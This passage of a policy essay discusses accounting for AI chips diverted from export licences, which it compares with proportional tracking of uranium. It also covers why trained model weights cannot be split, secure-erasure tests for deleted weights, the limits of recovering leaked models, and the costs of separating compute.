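When nuclear materials are mixed and can't be separated, regulators track them by proportion. Australia sells uranium for peaceful use only, and its conditions follow the uranium through each stage of processing. Plants abroad mix it with uranium from other suppliers, and no test can then show which atoms came from Australia. If a plant mixes 80 tonnes of Australian uranium with 20 tonnes of equivalent uranium from elsewhere, Australia's conditions apply to 80 percent of the product. They also apply to the same share of any plutonium that forms when a reactor uses that fuel.

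This method is unnecessary for the mixed chips because each has its own identity. Calling every chip "80 percent licensed" would only help the operator avoid finding the diverted ones.

Proportions are more useful for computing time. If the 10,000 chips run for 90 days, they provide 21.6 million chip-hours, of which 17.28 million come from licensed chips and 4.32 million from diverted ones. A customer who used a million chip-hours spread evenly across the cluster got 200,000 of them from diverted chips. BIS could use these figures to set a fine or work out how much the operator earned from the diversion.

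If the chips differed in speed, the auditor would have to weight them accordingly. If the diverted chips had been twice as fast as the others, they would have supplied a third of the computing instead of a fifth. Job logs that record which chips did which work are better evidence than an assumed even split, as long as the auditor has reason to trust them.

A model trained on the whole cluster cannot be divided this way. In each round of a typical training run, the chips work on different pieces of data, and the software combines their results to update the weights. After the first round, the weights already depend on all 10,000 chips. The diverted chips did not produce a separate fifth of the weights, so deleting a fifth would only damage the model. Unlike uranium, a model can also be copied, which leaves the accountants with two models to track.

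Regulators would have to choose a rule for the whole model. They could restrict any model trained partly on diverted chips. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on photos that customers had not agreed to share for that purpose. Regulators could instead restrict a model only if the share of its training done on diverted chips exceeded a threshold. The abandoned licence category for weights included a threshold for models built on published models, set in part at 25 percent of the total training. If the limit for diverted chips were also 25 percent, an operator could add about 2,660 of them to its 8,000 licensed chips without affecting the model's status.

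The diverted chips mainly saved time. Ignoring differences in efficiency, the 8,000 licensed chips alone would have needed about 112 days for the 90-day job. Making a customer discard its model over a 22-day head start seems excessive if the customer didn't know where the chips came from. A fine on the operator would be fairer. If the customer knew about the diversion, restricting the whole model is easier to justify, because a small penalty would leave the customer with most of what it wanted.

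### Can anyone prove that weights are gone?

When a licence or contract ends, a developer may ask a customer to delete its copy of the weights. The customer can sign a statement, show an auditor an empty folder or destroy the drives. These steps generally cannot prove that no copy remains, because the auditor cannot search everywhere one might be stored. Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a sworn statement, which makes lying riskier but does not reveal a hidden copy.

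An auditor can test a particular machine more rigorously. Computer scientists have designed a test called a proof of secure erasure, which would work roughly like this on an AI server:

1. The auditor disconnects the server from every other machine and establishes how much memory and storage it contains.
2. The auditor fills all of that space with new random data.
3. The auditor asks for randomly chosen blocks of the data and checks that the server returns them correctly and promptly.

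If an auditor fills a server with random data, which cannot be compressed, one terabyte of secretly kept weights leaves no room for one terabyte of the auditor's data. On a server with 33 terabytes of memory and storage in total, about 3 percent of the random data would then be missing. By the sampling formula for missing chips, 98 requests would give a 95 percent chance of detecting this. Filling the server at 10 gigabits per second would take a little over seven hours.

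The test doesn't work if the auditor overlooks a hidden drive or a connection to another computer. Sampling would also probably miss a stolen password or encryption key, which takes up only a few bytes. Researchers developed the method for small devices such as sensors, so its use on AI servers is still a proposal. It would be most useful before an operator returned or resold a server, when both sides want to know that the machine is clean. A successful test shows that the weights are no longer in that machine's memory, but someone may have copied them beforehand.

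If the customer only ever held encrypted weights, the developer can refuse to release the key again. Old copies of the file are then useless unless someone captured the key or the decrypted weights earlier.

### What replacing a model can achieve

A developer that cannot recover a leaked model can release a better one and control it more tightly. Honest customers will switch, and the leaked copy will lose value as rival models improve. But the leaked copy will keep all its capabilities. If it could help someone write malware when it leaked, it still can, although defenders may have since fixed some of the flaws that the malware would exploit.

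Cutting off updates has a similarly limited effect. The holder of the copy misses later improvements and corrections but can train the model further without the developer's help. A separate model trained on the original's answers doesn't receive the developer's updates in the first place.

Legal pressure is also weaker on the holder of a leaked model than on the holder of chips. Because the export category for closed weights no longer exists, a developer would usually have to rely on its contract and on trade-secret law. To enforce either, the developer must find whoever has the copy and probably sue in a foreign court.

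### Is it cheaper to keep things apart?

An operator could instead prevent mixing from the start by checking each chip's identity before connecting it, keeping chips from different licences in separate servers, and giving high-risk customers their own machines.

Separate machines can be expensive because customers cannot share spare capacity. If separation left an extra 5 percent of a 10,000-chip cluster idle, the lost rent would be about $8.8 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. A recovery could cost more but might never be necessary. Shutting the whole cluster for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million in lost rent, and repeating the 90-day training run would take another $43 million of computing. With a 10 percent chance each year of needing both, the expected cost would be about $5 million a year.

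With these assumed figures, an operator that considered only its own costs would accept the risk of mixing. Separation would pay for itself only if the chance of such a recovery were above about 18 percent a year. But the operator's costs leave out the harm to national security that the controls are meant to prevent, so a government cannot expect operators to choose separation on their own.

Separate records are a cheaper compromise. Recording the serial number and key of 10,000 chips on arrival would take about 1,670 hours at ten minutes each, and cost about $100,000 at $60 an hour. The operator could also log which chips each customer used and send the logs to an outsider. The customers could still share machines, but an auditor would have much of the information needed to separate them later.

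| What is mixed | Prevention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cheap and fairly reliable if someone checks each chip on arrival | Reliable if the maker's records are complete and the chips can still prove their identity |
| Users | Expensive with separate machines; cheaper but weaker with separate logs | Can end access, but cannot undo past computing |
| Weights | Most reliable if the developer keeps the weights at home and sells network access | Can clean known machines, but cannot find or recall every copy |

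For most cloud customers, separate records are probably enough. A government should require separate machines only where unauthorised use would be especially dangerous, such as when a customer has links to a foreign military. Records cannot protect weights in the same way, because even a complete record of a theft cannot recover the stolen copy.
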